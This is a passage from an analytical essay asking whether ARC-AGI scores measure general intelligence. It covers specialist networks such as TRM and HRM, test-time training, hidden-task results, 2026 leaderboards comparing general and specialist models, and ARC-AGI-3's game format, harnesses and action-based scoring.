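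Learning from other tasks is legitimate in itself. People also improve as they work through a book of puzzles, and Chollet notes that his definitions can be extended to learners that carry knowledge from one task to the next. TRM's developers can also separate training on known tasks from adaptation to new ones. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern trained a similar model on public tasks, then adjusted it on the demonstrations of unseen ARC-AGI-2 tasks during the competition, and it solved 6.67% of them. So such a network can occasionally adapt to tasks that its developer has never seen.

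People solve most of the original ARC tasks without practice, whereas TRM has to train repeatedly on many altered copies of each demonstration. In Chollet's formula, the developer's knowledge of which alterations are safe would count as priors, and the repetition would count as experience to the extent that the network is slow to absorb the information. Both increase the formula's denominator, but the ARC score is not adjusted for either.

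The two defences are hard to reconcile. If training on the demonstrations is ordinary adaptation, TRM's score is legitimate, and TRM did beat several language models at ARC. If the training is an unfair advantage, ARC's public evaluation allows it. A defender of ARC could answer that the training is legitimate but that TRM needed far more of it than a good learner should. I think this is the best answer, but a defender who gives it concedes that the raw score leaves out how efficiently a system learns, which is what Chollet most wanted to measure.

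### "ARC is only a necessary test"

Chollet gave a different answer in January 2025, before TRM existed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In his view, a system that fails it has almost no ability to adapt, while passing it shows some fluid intelligence but "says rather little" about how much.

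The strong conclusion therefore doesn't follow. A specialist's high score shows that a system can do well on ARC without being general, but not that a general system could do badly. To show that, critics would need a system that can clearly learn new kinds of task and still fails ARC. They can't simply cite the language models of early 2025, because whether those models had that ability is the point in dispute.

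The cost of this defence is that a high score becomes weak evidence of generality. How weak depends on a ratio:

probability that a general system gets the score ÷ probability that a specialist gets it.

TRM showed that a specialist trained on the test's tasks has a substantial chance of scoring 45%, which makes that score weaker evidence of generality. Its result tells us much less about specialists without such training. The same score could therefore be good evidence of generality for a system that hasn't trained on the test's tasks and poor evidence for TRM.

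In the same statement, Chollet also claimed that a system needs more than memorised skill to pass ARC. TRM could have refuted this claim, but its result is not a clear test. Chollet gave no pass mark, and TRM's 45% is far below the 85% on private tasks that the ARC Prize set for its grand prize. The frozen-network experiments also suggest that networks of this family have some ability to adapt, which is all that Chollet said a pass would show.

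Chollet and colleagues now use another criterion for general intelligence itself. They would accept that AGI exists once nobody can create new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No score on a fixed set of puzzles can show that this criterion has been met.

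## Do hidden tests and later versions of ARC answer the objection?

If TRM beat language models because its training had prepared it for the public tasks, a test that leaves less room for preparation should favour general systems. ARC Prize has tried hidden tasks, harder tasks and, since March 2026, a different kind of test.

### HRM and TRM on hidden tasks

HRM scored 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 32% on the 100 semi-private ones. ARC Prize called this drop "on the high side of normal variation", and wrote that a model overfitted to the public tasks could have fallen to about 10% or less. The semi-private tasks are somewhat harder, and with only 100 of them, chance can easily move a score by five points. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5% on the public tasks and 2% on the hidden ones. Both scores are too low to mean much.

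The semi-private result allows a fairer comparison with language models, because HRM and the language models attempted the same tasks. HRM's 32% is below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37% and o3-mini-high's 34.5%, but it is twice DeepSeek R1's 15.8%. The easier public tasks had inflated HRM's score, but on the semi-private tasks it still beat R1, which has about 25,000 times as many parameters.

TRM's hidden-set scores are less certain. The copy that ARC Prize trained scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize normally verifies results on semi-private tasks, but the networks it released from this work are for the public sets. One of them scored exactly 40% when Roye-Azar and colleagues ran it on the 400 public tasks, so ARC Prize's two scores may also be from public tasks. If they are from hidden tasks, TRM beat o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro on those tasks too.

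### What hidden tasks prevent

Hiding a task keeps its answer out of the training data. It also stops developers from choosing settings that happen to suit the task or writing a program that generates more examples of it. HRM's 32% is therefore good evidence that it had not simply memorised answers.

A hidden task still comes with demonstrations, so test-time training remains possible. If the row-filling task from the introduction were hidden, TRM's developer would never see it, but her program could train on its three demonstrations before attempting the test input. ARC Prize tested HRM this way, and training and testing together took more than nine hours.

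The competition's limit on computing power restricts this kind of training much more. Entrants get four L4 graphics cards for 12 hours. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern estimates this is about 1/32 of the computing power TRM's full training needs. He therefore did most of the training beforehand, on 1,280 public tasks: 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks, 160 from ConceptARC and the demonstrations of the 120 public evaluation tasks. After 48 hours of training on four H100s, the network solved 10% of the public evaluation tasks.

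During the competition, the program trained this network on the demonstrations of the hidden tasks for 12,500 steps, after more than 700,000 steps of earlier training. It then solved 6.67% of the hidden tasks, or eight out of 120. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% on semi-private tasks, equivalent to about six out of 120, so the language models of early 2025 were not clearly ahead on hidden tasks.

McGovern's other experiments suggest that the network had learned only a limited amount it could reuse. When he trained new task embeddings without changing the rest of the network, it solved almost none of the new tasks. More training did not help either. A network given more data and twice as much training scored 4.25% on the hidden tasks, and one trained for much longer on 230 difficult tasks scored 1.27%. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but they don't suggest that a TRM-sized network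 could do well on ARC-AGI-2 just by training longer.

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. According to NVIDIA, the team fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters. Chollet and colleagues write that the entry built on the 2024 ARChitects system and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and ARC Prize (2025) adds that it included parts based on TRM. Since McGovern's network scored only 6.67% by itself, most of NVARC's score probably came from the language model and the synthetic puzzles. The team prepared for the hidden tasks by training on invented ones that resembled them, and Hackett says no hidden test can rule out this kind of preparation.

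### General models overtake the small specialists

By December 2025, general models had scored higher than NVARC. ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for $2.20 per task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, for about $30 per task. NVARC's entry cost $0.20 per task.

Those scores are now far out of date. The table below compares general models from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of November 2026, with small networks trained mainly on ARC-like puzzles. The figures for FloydARC and Loop-ViT come from ocxlabs, which published FloydARC.

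| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | General | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 98.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| Beam 1.0 | General | 74.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | General | 53.5 | 10.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | General | 22.7 | 1.9 |
| FloydARC (154 million parameters) | Specialist | 70.5 | 15.3 |
| Loop-ViT (11 million) | Specialist | 61.2 | 10.3 |
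| TRM (7 million) | Specialist | 44.6 | 7.8 |

The best general models now score much higher than the small specialists, especially on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who cites TRM's 2025 ranking as a counterexample should add that it no longer holds for leading models.

Weaker general models still score lower than specialists. Loop-ViT scores higher on ARC-AGI-1 than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released in July 2026. But the specialists' figures are probably for the easier public tasks, so this comparison has the same flaw as the original one. The 2026 competition provides a better example. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Despite its name, that leaderboard used semi-private tasks in the 2025 competition. If it still does, this small model beat Beam 1.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite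 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on hidden tasks.

Larger purpose-built systems have come close to the best general models. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%, compared with 93.8% for the general model Claude Fable 5.2. A reader could not tell from those two scores alone which system had been built for the competition.

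Scores like TRM's have also become cheap to achieve. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Overfitting by general models

General models may also owe part of their scores to preparation. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names without being prompted, so it had probably seen ARC data in training. That data could have taught it what kinds of rules to expect, although knowing the colours would not help it find a new rule.

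Chollet and colleagues explain that a reasoning model can adapt to problems somewhat different from those it has trained on. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model that has trained on enough public material can therefore do well on them without having seen their answers.

The general models may have taken the lead recently because they are better at learning new tasks, better prepared for ARC, or both. Their lead is therefore not clear evidence that the test ranks systems by generality.

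### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the demonstration pairs with games. Each turn, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes the games as giving the player no rules, goals or labels for the objects. The player has to try actions to work out what they do and what counts as winning.

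The published version of TRM could not play these games, because its training compares each answer with a known correct grid and a new game has none. A modified network could still learn, for example by predicting the next screen after each move, but it would have to play the game before it had any data to train on.

The scoring penalises unnecessary moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with a human baseline, then combines the results by game. The Decoder reports that the score uses the square of the ratio of the baseline to the AI's number of actions. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

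Counting actions brings the score closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the number of actions measures how much experience a system needs in a new game. The score still doesn't account for what the system learned before the game or how much computing it does between moves.

#### Systems built for the test

ARC Prize says that one aim of ARC-AGI-3 is to prevent task-specific overfitting, including when developers build agents with knowledge of the public games. It tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, so that none has extra information or strategy. It therefore runs general models in a minimal Standard harness, which is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. Purpose-built systems compete separately, under strict computing limits.

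A harness can contain a lot of preparation. Noqta, a technology site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness designed around particular public games. More general harnesses can also change scores a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in an ordinary test, and 95.35% with a harness by Zeng and colleagues that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Zeng and colleagues reported the second score themselves, and they reran the games with weaker results at a higher reasoning setting.

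But a minimal harness can lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Neither setting contains any information about the games. ARC Prize now also reports scores with a Provider Adapter, which lets models use such features.

#### Current scores

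When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, people could solve all 135 games, while the leading models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter. These are the latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's report:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
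| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The best purpose-built entry in the 2026 competition, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, well below all three models with the Provider Adapter but above two of them in the Standard harness. The comparison is rough, because competition entries run offline with much less computing power. Tufa Labs' entry also may not be a specialist in the sense that TRM is, because ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's mid-year version as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

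ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was wrong. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who completed the level. This is much stronger evidence of an ability to learn than a high score on the grid puzzles, because the model had to gather its own information and needed little of it. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes Astra AGI.

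### A concession or a plan?

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, before either HRM or TRM, and ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 that summer. Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM paper appeared in October, so neither version was a response to it. Chollet had already said in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can still create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. By this criterion, every version of ARC is temporary, and its makers should replace it once AI catches up with people.

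The plan does involve accepting part of the objection. If a fixed set of puzzles measured generality reliably, developers' preparation would not make it less reliable. Chollet and colleagues cite overfitting as a reason why the design has to change, and the separate category for purpose-built systems reflects the fact that a score means little without knowing how a system was prepared. Both points support the weak reading of the critics' claim, that raw ARC scores cannot rank different kinds of system by generality.

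Critics could also complain that ARC can never count in AI's favour if its makers revise it whenever AI succeeds. ARC Prize answers that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so when AI masters a version, part of that gap has closed. This is reasonable, but it means that results are most informative when a version is new and developers have had little chance to prepare for it. Even early results can mislead, since the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low partly because a harness discarded the models' reasoning.

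Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. This version will have the same problem, because developers will be able to prepare for its format once they have seen examples.
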